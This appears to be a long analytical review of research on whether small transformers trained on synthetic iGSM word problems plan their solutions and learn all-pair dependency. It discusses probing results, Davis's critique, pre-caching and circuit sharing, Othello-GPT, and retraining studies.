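A model could solve these problems crudely, by calculating every quantity it has the inputs for until it reaches the one in the question. Ye and colleagues call this a "level-0" skill. A model with a "level-1" skill calculates only what is needed to answer the question.

They illustrate the difference with a problem where X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the goal is to find Y. A level-0 solution might calculate X = 5, E = 8 and Y = 7. A level-1 solution skips E, which isn't needed to find Y.

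Their models almost always produced level-1 solutions. In correct solutions to ordinary problems, the average number of unneeded quantities was at most 0.01 at every length. It rose on re-asked problems, to 0.12 for the medium model at 23 operations and 0.44 for the hard model at 32. Even Davis accepted this result and found it rather interesting.

Every training solution was also as short as possible, so in one sense the models were only imitating what they had seen, but it isn't obvious how they did so. Suppose the school problem also gave the number of messenger backpacks in each dance studio. A solver could write that number down immediately, but it would be useless. To leave it out, a model has to distinguish it from the 17 and the 13 before writing anything. People often do this by working backwards from the question, perhaps with notes. These models wrote no notes, so they had to make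 the selection in their activations. Puduppully and colleagues suggest the models may have had an easier way, because every training question asks for the end of the problem's main chain of calculations.

The AGI claim is based on the "level-2" skill, which is knowing, for every two quantities A and B, whether A depends on B, directly or through other quantities. Ye and colleagues call this all-pair dependency. In the small example, E and Y each depend on X, and there are no other dependencies. The school problem has eight quantities, including the two implied ones, which make 56 ordered pairs. In 25 of these, the first quantity depends on the second. For example, Riverview High's film studios depend on Central High's, through the school daypacks and then the total backpacks in each film studio. Finding Central High's backpacks doesn't require knowing this.

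### Six probes

The researchers trained probes for six tasks to find out what information the models had about a problem. The table applies each task to the school problem. In the last four, the model has just written the fifth row of the solution, which gives the number of backpacks in each film studio.

| What the probe has to predict | Where in the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does A depend on B? | After the problem, before the question | Riverview High's film studios on Central High's: yes |
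| Does the answer need A? | After the question, before the solution | Riverview High's film studios: no |
| Has the solution already calculated A? | Between solution sentences | Backpacks in each film studio: yes |
| What is A's value? | Between solution sentences | Backpacks in each film studio: 22 |
| Could the next sentence calculate A? | Between solution sentences | Riverview High's film studios: yes |
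| Could it calculate A, and does the answer need A? | Between solution sentences | Riverview High's film studios: no |

An ordinary probe reads one fact from the activations at one position. Here each quantity or pair has its own fact, and the names vary from problem to problem, so the researchers had to specify the quantities in the input. They cut off the text at the chosen point and added the name of A, or the names of A and B, between special markers. They then ran this text through the trained model with its weights frozen and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's activations at the final marker.

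They also allowed one small change to the model's input. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers let training adjust these lists because a problem followed by bare names looks nothing like the text the model had learned from. The adjustment had a rank of 8, so the change to each token's list had to be a mixture of the same eight patterns. They reasoned that so small a change could not solve the tasks by itself. To check this, they trained the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. If the probe did much better on the trained model, the information must have come mostly from what that model had learned.

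### How well the probes did

A probe's overall accuracy can be misleading if most of the correct answers are the same. A probe that always answered "no" would be right 83% of the time on the dependency task and 92% of the time on the last task in the table. The researchers therefore also reported accuracy on the "yes" cases alone, where that probe would score zero.

The most important cases for the level-2 claim are those where A depends on B but the answer doesn't need A. The probes got 99.2% to 99.6% of these right with the question at the end, on problems of training length and on longer ones, and 97.8% to 99.5% with the question at the beginning. Only the results with the question at the end support the claim that the information is available before the model sees the question.

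A problem with 20 quantities has 380 ordered pairs, so a probe with about 99% accuracy per pair would get about four of them wrong. That accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a model has a perfect map of each problem.

The other probes were also accurate. On medium problems, the probe for whether the answer needs a quantity was 99.8% accurate at 15 operations and 94.7% at 23. This probe uses the text before the solution begins, which is why Ye and colleagues say the model plans ahead. On the "yes" cases for the last task, accuracy fell from 99.7% on problems of training length to 93.4% at 23 operations.

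These results are good evidence that training gave the models a way to work out dependencies, but weaker evidence that a model has worked out every dependency by the end of the problem. The names of A and B go through all 12 layers, and at each layer the model can use its activations for the earlier text, so it could do some of the work after it reads the names. A model with random weights could not do this, so the researchers' check does not rule it out. To rule it out, they would have needed to read the dependencies from activations that came before the names.

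### Mistakes and depth

Ye and colleagues also used the probes to study errors. On re-asked problems originally requiring 15 operations, the medium model included 332 unneeded quantities in its correct solutions. Before the solution began, the probe had wrongly classified 227 of these (68%) as needed for the answer. Across all quantities in re-asked problems of this length, the same probe was wrong only 6.6% of the time. For the hard model, the share of unneeded quantities that had been misclassified in this way was 76% to 83%, depending on problem length. The probes could therefore often predict an unneeded step before the model wrote anything.

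The link was weaker for wrong solutions. The researchers looked at the first quantity in each that the model calculated wrongly or too early. In the 23-operation problems, the probe for quantities both ready and needed had given a false positive for 58% of these, and the probe for readiness alone had done so for only 29%. The 29% is still far above the usual error rate of about 1%, but it leaves many mistakes unexplained. The researchers didn't alter the activations to see whether the mistakes would go away, so these are correlations.

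GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading models, made the same two kinds of mistake. They calculated quantities they didn't need, and they tried to calculate others before the inputs were ready. The researchers gave each model five solved examples and 30 problems at each length, using arithmetic modulo 5 to make the calculations easier. GPT-4o solved all 30 problems with three operations but only 15 with 11. Always answering zero would have been right about 30% of the time, because multiplying by zero anywhere in a chain often makes the final answer zero.

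The experiment also found that depth, the number of layers in a model, mattered more than size. A 20-layer model solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer model about twice as large solved 27.3%. Depth may help because the model traces back from the question over several layers. Consistent with this, probes showed that early layers were good at identifying necessary quantities only when those were one or two steps from the question, and that deeper layers were better at identifying more distant ones.

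In their longer account of the work, Ye and colleagues add two qualifications. A single layer may be able to do more than one step of reasoning, so a model doesn't necessarily need a layer for every step. And a model would need fewer layers if the training solutions included the backward reasoning ("I want X, which needs Y, which needs Z"). This agrees with the path-star experiments, where models solved the task easily once they could write the path backwards. The iGSM models, though, appear to have learned to work backwards without ever seeing it written out. Ye and colleagues think this matters for AGI because ordinary texts often leave out this kind of planning.

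### What the researchers claimed

Ye and colleagues say all-pair dependency is, to their knowledge, the first evidence that a language model can learn useful skills beyond those it needs to fit its pretraining data. They suggest it could be "a preliminary signal of where the G in AGI can come from." In the longer account, they explain the G as generalising to skills not taught in the training data.

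In one footnote, the researchers defend calling the skill extra, a label Davis disputes, by pointing out that the training solutions calculate only necessary quantities. In a second footnote, they say they consider sorting out the relationships among things in a text to be a general skill. They suggest that, with further training on instructions, this skill might help a model discover causal relationships or work out what happens when one quantity changes.

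The researchers say they do not want to overstate how directly the findings apply to larger models such as GPT-4 or to harder mathematics. They also accept that iGSM may be very different from the text that large models train on, though they expect future models to train on more synthetic mathematics.

The argument's least tested step is the one from all-pair dependency to general intelligence. The probes measured dependencies only within iGSM problems. To show that the skill was general in the second footnote's sense, the researchers would have had to train the model on a new task, such as questions about causes, and compare it with a model that had never learned the dependencies.

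## Was the extra skill really unnecessary for the training task?

In August 2024, Davis rejected the claim by Ye and colleagues that all-pair dependency was an unnecessary skill. He thought it "not at all surprising" that knowing the dependencies would help a model trained to predict tokens. He also denied that the finding was new. Researchers already knew that transformers learn which words are associated in meaning, and he saw the dependencies as a weak version of those associations.

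The comparison with word associations isn't very convincing. The association between "cat" and "dog" holds throughout the training text, so a model can store it in its weights. In iGSM, the program draws most dependencies anew for each problem, so the model has to work them out from the problem's text. But Davis's main objection doesn't rely on this comparison.

Ye and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. Their ICLR version, which appeared the following year, keeps the claim and the footnote defending it. In their conference slides, they say that the skill is not needed to solve the problems, but also that it explains how the model finds the shortest solutions. Both can be true if the model uses the skill but could have solved the problems without it. But in that case the skill helped the model predict its training text, which is roughly what Davis said.

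### What "unnecessary" could mean

In a footnote, Ye and colleagues defend the claim that the skill is not required, in the sense that some other method would solve the same problems. The claim is true but weak, because it holds for almost any skill. Even a huge table of token frequencies would fit the training data.

The footnote also says that the training data never includes all-pair dependency, so nothing taught it to the model. This is only partly true. Of the 25 dependencies in the school problem, 14 are between quantities that the written solution calculates, so a reader could recover them from its steps. The other 11 involve the two Riverview High quantities, which the solution leaves out. The problem text implies all 25, but no passage lists them.

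A much stronger claim is that the skill is not useful, so a model with it would predict the training text no better than one without it. If a model learned such a skill anyway, it really would have gone beyond what its training rewarded. Davis objects to this claim. To assess the claim, we need to know how next-token training can produce a calculation that does not help predict the next token.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

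A transformer predicts each token partly from activations it computed at earlier positions, which it reads through a mechanism called attention. Researchers have found that the activations at one position often contain information about tokens further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even though it is irrelevant to the next one. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

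In a detective novel, keeping track of which room the characters are in helps a model predict both the next sentence and later ones, so this could be an example of breadcrumbs. Working out that the butler's alibi is false may not help it predict anything until the last chapter, so a model that worked this out when it first read the alibi would be pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues measure pre-caching by preventing it. Ordinary training uses the penalty for a wrong prediction to adjust the calculations at that position and at the earlier positions that fed into it. Their myopic training blocks the adjustments to earlier positions, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. They call the resulting increase in the average penalty the myopia gap.

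They then designed a task that a small model could do well only by pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability p, it must instead output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this by calculating the sine for each number as it arrives, even though the sine is useless at that position, and then adding up ten stored values when it needs the sum.

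When p is 0.01, the chance that the model never uses a given sine is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Probes showed that models learned to calculate the sines anyway. The error, scaled by p, was 0.096 after ordinary training and 1.10 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. A model can therefore learn to compute values in advance that it will usually never use. It would be doing the same thing if it worked out dependencies for questions it is never asked.

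Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in ordinary language. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, and its average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens scored 5.33, so most of the benefit of context did not require pre-caching. The gap between ordinary and myopic training mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights.

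### Where the training signal comes from

A model can also do a calculation at positions where it is useless because the same calculation is useful at other positions. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training adjusts them to do a useful calculation at the fiftieth token, the model may also do it at the fifth, even if it doesn't help there. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

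They separate it from the other causes by splitting up the gradient, which lists how much the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to decide how to adjust the weights. They choose a position i and a layer, and call the activations there r. The gradient of the total penalty L then has three parts:

∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

Let L_j be the penalty for the prediction made at position j. Let L_j* be the same penalty with r treated as fixed, so that no adjustment can pass through r. The three parts are:

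- direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i*, the signal from the very next token that passes through r
- pre-cached = the sum of ∇L_j − ∇L_j* over all positions after i, the signal from later tokens that passes through r
- shared = the sum of ∇L_j* over all positions, the signal that changes the weights without passing through r

The starred terms cancel when the parts are added, so every adjustment belongs to one of the three.

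Rofin and colleagues first tried this on a toy task called Majority. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, such as C A B A A C B A B A. The next ten repeat whichever token was most common, which here is A. Keeping track of the most common token doesn't help predict the first half, because those tokens are random, but probes could still read the most common token there.

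To test the possible causes, the researchers used myopic training to prevent pre-caching and separate weights for the two halves of the sequence to prevent circuit sharing. With both restrictions in place, the models represented the most common token least reliably during the first half. Lifting either restriction improved the probes' performance.

In a harder version, the second half repeats the token that most often came after an A. A two-layer model can solve this by marking every position that follows an A, then counting the tokens at the marked positions. Myopic models could not learn the task, because the marks help only with later predictions. Pre-caching can therefore produce a calculation that never helps with the next token, which circuit sharing cannot do because it only spreads calculations that already help with the next token somewhere.

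Myopic training also hurt performance more in their language experiment than in the one by Wu and colleagues. Tiny models trained on children's stories averaged a penalty of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech did about equally well on both kinds of model, so the myopic models were not missing simple grammar. The two studies used different models and texts, and it is still unclear how much pre-caching ordinary language requires.

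### A board that training never showed

Othello-GPT is an earlier example of a model learning something its training did not seem to require. It is a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

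In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input listed only the squares where discs were placed, not the rules, the colours or the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. The researchers also trained a version on data that left out every game starting on one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so the model could not simply have been recalling games.

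They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best nonlinear probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on a network with random weights were wrong about 26%. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes work if the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

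The model also used this information. When Li and colleagues changed its activations so that a probe read one disc as the opposite colour, its predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard found similar board features in seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have found comparable representations in models trained on chess.

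But the model doesn't need the whole board to predict the next move. Some discs could change colour without making any move legal or illegal, so Rofin and colleagues sorted the occupied squares by whether they affected the next move. They trained their own Othello model, then repeated the training exactly and measured how much each part of the gradient helped to build the model's final representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number means that the part helped.

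| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that did not affect the next move, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero. The model learned them anyway, probably mostly through circuit sharing, with a smaller contribution from pre-caching. But it learned them less well than the squares that did affect the next move, and the difference in probe performance grew in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues suggest this is why other researchers found the model's picture of the board fragile, especially when different boards allowed the same next moves. These estimates come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

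Othello-GPT tracks discs that don't affect which moves are currently legal, which casts doubt on Ye and colleagues' claim to have the first evidence of a model learning skills it did not need. They could reply that tracking the whole board is necessary because those discs may affect which moves are legal later. But by the same reasoning, their own model may need to learn dependencies that are irrelevant to the current question, because the next question could be about them.

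### Applying this to the word problems

Rofin and colleagues did not study iGSM, so we can only infer how their decomposition would apply to it. The way the program builds problems gives us some evidence.

To answer a question about A, a solver needs exactly the quantities that A depends on. If someone asked for the number of film studios at Riverview High, a solver would need the five other quantities that number depends on. All-pair dependency is therefore the skill the model was trained on, applied to questions the problem doesn't ask. Each training solution lists the correct quantities for one question, and over millions of problems the questions cover many kinds of quantity.

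Davis did not explain how knowing the dependencies would help with prediction, but it may help the model predict the text of the problems. Ye and colleagues joined problems and solutions into continuous passages for next-token training, so the model presumably had to predict the problems too. Dependencies in iGSM never form a loop, so if film studios depend on daypacks, the sentence that defines daypacks cannot mention film studios.

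In the school problem, the fifth sentence defines the number of school daypacks in each dance studio. The first four sentences have already established that six of the other seven quantities depend on this number, so if the fifth mentions one of the seven, it can only be the messenger backpacks in each film studio. A model that spread its probability evenly over all seven would have a penalty of ln 7, or about 1.95, for the choice of name, while one that had worked out the dependencies would have almost none. The sentence gives the number as 17, but until 17 appears, the model has to allow for either a number or another quantity. This is direct learning, and it rewards knowledge of dependencies whether or not they matter to the answer.

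Pre-caching could add to this when the question comes last. After reading the question, the model has only a few tokens and 12 layers to work out which quantities it needs before it starts the solution. Tracing some dependencies while reading the problem would leave less to do at the end, and preparing for several possible questions might be worthwhile even though the model will get only one. The sine task shows that training can produce such preparation.

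The shuffled sentences limit how early the model can prepare. The first sentence of the school problem defines Riverview High's film studios, but only the second shows that they depend on Central High's. The model can't look ahead, so it has to work out this dependency at a later position than the first sentence.

When the question comes first, preparing for other questions does not obviously help the model solve the problem. Yet the probes were still accurate, even for quantities the answer did not need. Circuit sharing could explain this. The weights that trace what one quantity depends on also process the sentences about all the others, so the model may trace those dependencies too. To avoid this, the model would have to learn an extra mechanism, for little gain. Another possible explanation is that the model is trained to predict the problem text, which rewards the same knowledge in both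 formats. This result is therefore evidence against pre-caching as the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish between the other two.

### Did the probe ask the question?

These explanations all assume that the model has worked out the dependencies before the researchers add the names of A and B to the text. That is uncertain, as explained in the last section.

This input looks a lot like a question to a model trained with the question last. In training, a sentence naming a quantity came after the problem, and the model then had to find everything that quantity depended on. Naming A in a probe may trigger the same search. If so, the probe would succeed even if the model had not worked out all the dependencies beforehand.

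The explanation is less straightforward when the question comes first, because the model never had to answer a question placed after the problem. But each sentence of a solution starts by naming a quantity, and the model then has to find the quantities used to calculate it. A probe could also build on that ability.

Ye and colleagues also trained each probe for the medium model for 100,000 steps, as many as the model itself, with half as many examples per step. The poor results with random weights show that this training could not produce the skill on its own. But it could have tuned the probe's small input adjustment to trigger a search that the trained model could already do.

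### How to separate the explanations

Four changes to the experiment would help to tell these possibilities apart.

| Possibility | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out the dependencies before it sees the names | Save the activations from the problem text and give the names only to the probe | The probe still succeeds |
| Predicting the problem text rewards the skill | Remove the penalty for wrong predictions in the problem and question | Dependencies become harder to read |
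| The model prepares for possible questions | Use myopic training with the question first and with it last | Performance falls more with the question last |
| The model applies a trained skill where nothing rewards it | Remove the same penalty, and never make one category of quantity, such as organs, relevant to an answer | The probe still finds dependencies among organs |

Giving the names only to the probe is the most important change for testing whether the model works out dependencies before anyone asks about them. The probe would have to find the relevant quantities in the saved activations itself, so it would need to be more complex than a linear classifier. Training another copy of the probe on a network with random weights would show how much of the result came from the probe rather than the model. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the activations might contain the dependencies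 in a form the probe could not read.

The other three changes involve training new models. Researchers would need to check that these models still solved ordinary problems about equally well, because a model that had learned less overall would probably be worse at dependencies too.

The test with organs comes closest to what Ye and colleagues want to show. Tracing dependencies among organs would not help the model predict or solve the problem. If the model traced them anyway, it would have extended a skill to a category where training never rewarded it, though it would still be applying the same skill to the same kind of sentence.

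For now, all-pair dependency is unnecessary only in the sense that the model could have solved its training problems without it. Davis is probably right that it helped with prediction, although neither he nor Ye and colleagues tested this. The model may also find dependencies only when a probe names the quantities. Even then, it can find them for quantities that the answer doesn't need, so it can trace dependencies beyond the question it was asked. That is a real but modest kind of generality, much less than learning a skill that training gave the model no reason to learn.

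## Did the model plan, and do the findings carry over to ordinary word problems?

Davis fully accepted the finding that the model learned to write the shortest solutions. He thought this implied planning, because a system could not reliably leave out unneeded steps unless it had worked out the whole solution first. His main complaint was that the problems were too unlike real word problems to reveal anything about how AI systems handle real ones. In September 2026, Puduppully and colleagues kept the problems, retrained the models, and questioned whether short solutions are evidence of planning.

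### Davis's objections to the problems

Every sentence in an iGSM problem sets the number of each X's Y equal to some combination of other such numbers. Davis calls the results gibberish, and a phrase like "The number of each The Fresh Market's Ice Cream" would not make sense even with the plurals corrected. The problems are also very long. The hard example from Ye and colleagues has 26 sentences before the question.

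For contrast, Davis quotes a GSM8K problem about a Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 yesterday evening, and 18 fewer this morning than yesterday morning. After selling some, she has 24 gallons left. The task is to find how much she earned at $3.50 a gallon, which is $616. The arithmetic is easy, but a reader has to know that selling milk leaves her with less milk and more money, and that "twice a day" doesn't mean to multiply by two. Ye and colleagues deliberately left out this kind of common sense.

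Arithmetic modulo 23 makes the problems even stranger. Davis points out that seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies between them. Adding one cookie to 22 leaves none, so "more" loses its usual meaning, and iGSM can't include questions about who has more or whether there is enough for everyone. Davis accepts that ordinary arithmetic would have produced enormous numbers after 21 random operations. He suggests instead giving every quantity a plausible value first, say between 1 and 50, and then writing sentences that fit those values.

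He also denies that the network is a language model of any kind, because he says it trained on a few hundred words and about half a dozen sentence structures. The vocabulary is somewhat larger, since the generator has about 1,600 names for items. The network is also a language model in the usual technical sense, because it assigns probabilities to the next token. His stronger point is that training data shapes a network's abilities at least as much as its design does, so sharing a design with GPT-2 does not make this network a small GPT-2.

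### How varied are the problems?

Ye and colleagues call their data highly diverse because medium problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates. Davis replies that this is a small number for a sequence of 15 steps. He takes the fifteenth root of 7 billion and gets about 3.9 choices per step.

The fifteenth root of 7 billion is about 4.5, not 3.9, which is the fifteenth root of 700 million. The 7 billion is also a lower bound, so the true figure could be higher. Neither correction weakens his point much, because four or five choices per step is still few.

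Davis's comparison with English is less fair. He estimates that English has more than 10^50 meaningful 15-word sentences, or over 2,000 choices per word. But that count includes every change of vocabulary, whereas Ye and colleagues removed all names and numbers before counting. By their measure, the GSM8K training set has at most about 8,000 templates. iGSM therefore has far more kinds of solution than GSM8K, which is what matters for ruling out memorised templates, though Davis is right that its language is much less varied.

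### The case for artificial problems

Davis expected the reply that he had missed the point, since the experiment was meant to be idealised, like the simplified systems physicists study. The case for such experiments is strong because researchers know exactly what a model has seen, can change one feature at a time, and can check every step of a solution by program. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers could use existing language models to rewrite iGSM problems in natural English while keeping their logic.

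Davis doesn't object to idealised experiments, but he asks why the researchers used word problems for this one when they could have trained the network on equations modulo 23. He says he would not have written his long critique if the researchers had presented the paper as a study of arithmetic constraints.

A partial answer to his question is that solving iGSM problems requires knowing some unstated categories, such as the kinds of backpack, and bare equations would not require this knowledge. But this is a small part of understanding language. It seems fair to treat the results as evidence about tracing dependencies, and to ask separately whether they apply to ordinary problems.

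At least one pattern appears in both settings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, further trained Qwen2.5-Math models on real mathematics problems. Easier problems helped most when there were few examples, and harder ones helped most when there were more. They found the same pattern when they trained one of these models on iGSM, where they could also see why. Training on easy problems improved accuracy on easy test problems but reduced it on hard ones, while training on a small number of very hard problems reduced it on both. This supports using iGSM to study the effects of training data, but it doesn't show that findings about hidden planning also carry over.

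### Retraining the models

Puduppully and colleagues followed the medium recipe and trained their own models from scratch. Their program checked whether each step used only quantities already calculated, whether those were exactly the ones needed, whether the arithmetic was correct, and whether the solution ended with the requested quantity. They scored the final answer separately.

| Operations | Original model, answer and steps correct | Retrained model, answer and steps correct | Retrained model, answer correct |
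|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 77.0% | 83.3% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 68.1% | 77.8% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 53.2% | 67.8% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 39.7% | 58.0% |

The results agree at 15 operations, the longest problems in training, and then diverge. By 23 operations, the gap under the same scoring rule is 37 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs explain some of it, since one run of the recipe got 58.0% of answers right at this length and a second got 47.3%. Doubling the training hardly helped. But the original result is unlikely to be a lucky run, because even an 8-layer model of similar size scored 76.8% in Ye and colleagues' comparison of depths. Puduppully and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from an undocumented detail in the original training or testing.

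Accuracy also fell sharply in another group's study, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), when a model trained on similar problems with up to 15 operations was tested on problems with 16 to 22. The retrained models still solved many problems longer than any they had trained on. For comparison, always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time. So the evidence still supports the claim that the models can go beyond their training length, but how far beyond is now much less certain.

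### Right answers with wrong steps

At 23 operations, 750 of the retrained model's 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) came with invalid solutions, up from 0.5% at 15 operations. About half of these solutions had visible faults, such as using a letter the model had never defined. The other 384 looked fine on their own, and their mistakes could be found only by checking the solutions against the problem.

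These answers were probably right by luck. In 234 of the 384, the model used the wrong quantity but got the same value the right one would have given. In another 119, it got a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero. The model probably didn't work out the answers some other way and then write faulty solutions to go with them, since a version trained to answer without written steps scored only 17.7% at this length, barely better than always answering zero.

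Most other tests of reasoning score only the final answer, so they can overstate how often a model reasons correctly. On problems with 23 operations, the retrained model gave the right final answer to 58.0% but found a valid solution to 39.7%.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on solutions to other problems. A model might read a problem about sharks and learn to write a solution about canned peas, followed by the right number of shark bones. These models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems as long as those in training. Models with no written steps did better, at 88%. The results are clearer when split by problem length.

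| Operations | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on solutions to other problems | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| 11 | 100% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

The overall averages are high because most of the problems are short. A 12-layer network can evidently do about seven operations in its activations without writing out any useful steps, but beyond that it needs correct written steps. This gives some support to Ye and colleagues' view that much of the reasoning doesn't appear in the written output, and a rough idea of how much the network can do that way.

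However, written steps can help without being readable. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each training solution into a single block, and the models learned to write scrambled openings too. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made no real difference to accuracy, perhaps because a solution always opens with something that needs no earlier result. With 30% scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9%, still three times the score with no written steps.

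### Does a short solution show planning?

Ye and colleagues took the model's use of the shortest solutions as a sign that it planned before writing. Puduppully and colleagues doubt this for several reasons, one being that every training solution was already as short as possible. When they trained a model on padded solutions, which calculate every quantity in the problem, it wrote padded solutions too. On problems needing 15 operations, it included an average of 2.45 unneeded quantities, while the model trained on the shortest solutions included almost none.

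This shows that the model's brevity came from the training solutions, but it doesn't explain how the ordinary model determined which quantities to leave out.

Another doubt is that the longest problems often gave the model nothing to leave out. Each problem states at most 20 quantities, so an answer that needs 23 operations tends to use all of them. Puduppully and colleagues found that 60% of problems of that length stated no unneeded quantity, compared with 38% at 15 operations. The near-perfect brevity that Ye and colleagues reported on the longest problems is therefore less impressive than it seemed.

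The most serious reason to doubt that the model planned comes from the training questions. According to Puduppully and colleagues, every one asks for a quantity that nothing else in the problem depends on. If so, a model could ignore the question, calculate towards the end of the chain, and still appear to select the quantities needed to answer it.

This is not correct as stated. In the school problem, the question is about backpacks at Central High, and the number of dance studios at Riverview High depends on that number. A model that aimed to compute a quantity nothing else depends on would have kept calculating after reaching the answer. Other problems can have the same structure. According to Ye and colleagues' appendix, the unneeded quantities that the generator adds last can depend on anything already in the problem, including the quantity in the question.

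A weaker version of the objection is true. In training, the question is always about the last quantity in the main chain, the part needed for the answer, and never about one halfway along it. A model could therefore learn to recognise this chain and calculate all of it, as long as it also learned to stop before the extra quantities that depend on the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues ran two tests to see whether the ordinary model does this. In one, they enlarged the problems so that each typically had 6 to 11 sentences the question didn't need, but kept the question at the end of the main chain. Even so, only 0.4% to 1.3% of the model's correct solutions contained an unneeded quantity.

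The other used re-asked problems, where the new question may need only part of the main chain. The table gives the share of correct solutions to problems originally requiring 20 operations that contained at least one unneeded quantity.

| Problems | Original question | Re-asked question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Enlarged | 1.3% | 9.6% |

Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities the model computed in its extra steps came from the original chain, although that chain contained only 18% to 28% of the unneeded quantities it could have added. The model had clearly learned to treat the original chain as necessary.

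The habit of writing unneeded quantities in Ye and colleagues' models is probably a general one that training had no reason to correct. If the models were preparing for the likely question while reading the problem and then failing to adjust to a different one, seeing the question first should have helped. But on re-asked problems of 23 operations, they wrote an average of 0.16 unneeded quantities with the question at the beginning and 0.12 with it at the end.

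Puduppully and colleagues conclude that brevity depends on how the questions are posed and that the standard test cannot distinguish brevity from planning. They are right about the standard test, but their re-asked problems are a better test, and the model did fairly well on them. It answered 86.9% of the standard re-asked problems correctly, and more than 96% of those solutions contained nothing unnecessary. A model that calculated the whole main chain would have failed this test nearly every time.

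So the model selects quantities to suit the question, including questions of a kind it never trained on, though with a bias towards the expected chain. It is harder to establish whether it selects them in advance. A model could decide one step at a time, by checking whether each candidate leads to the quantity in the question, although Davis thought the selection must come first. The evidence for planning in advance is still the original probe, which could usually identify the necessary quantities before the solution began. Nobody has yet changed that information inside the model to see whether the solution changes too.

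### When larger models work out their answers

Researchers have made such changes in larger models, but to study the values of quantities rather than the choice of steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) examined nine pretrained models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 billion to 34 billion weights. The models solved small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and wrote out their steps. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer at each position in the text to find out when the values of A and B first became readable.

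Before the models began writing, the best probes for A were right only 18% to 26% of the time, and those for B 29% to 67%. Once the models were writing their steps, the best probes for both were right more than 93% of the time. The models apparently worked out most values as they wrote, even in problems this short. The researchers then replaced some activations with those from a different problem. Swapping activations at the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, but swapping them at the original question had little effect.

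This does not contradict Ye and colleagues. They claimed that their model identified in advance which quantities it would need, not that it had computed their values. Kudo and colleagues came closer to testing that claim when they added a third equation that the answer did not require, such as C = 4 + 5. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the probes for C never did better than 44%, even after the model had started writing, whereas those for B reached 100%. The model seems not to have computed the irrelevant sum. But before it started writing, the probes for B reached only 48%, hardly better than those for C, so they give no sign that the model had already identified B as a quantity it would need.

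Kudo and colleagues call the written steps faithful because the answers depended on them. This is compatible with the invalid solutions above, since a model can rely on its written steps and still get some of them wrong, particularly on problems longer than those it trained on.

### Closer to ordinary problems

*GSM-Infinite* (2025) extended the iGSM design to test general-purpose models. It uses ordinary arithmetic instead of arithmetic modulo 23, which removes one of Davis's objections, and adds division and problems that run in reverse. It tested 18 models, increasing the number of operations until each model's accuracy fell below 5%. It also tested ten of them on versions padded with irrelevant text to as many as 32,000 tokens, where the smaller models failed completely.

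Puduppully and colleagues report that accuracy on these problems follows an S-shaped curve, staying high at first and then dropping as operations are added. The general-purpose models thus had the same broad weakness as the small ones. But the models tested were from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to where the drop would come today.

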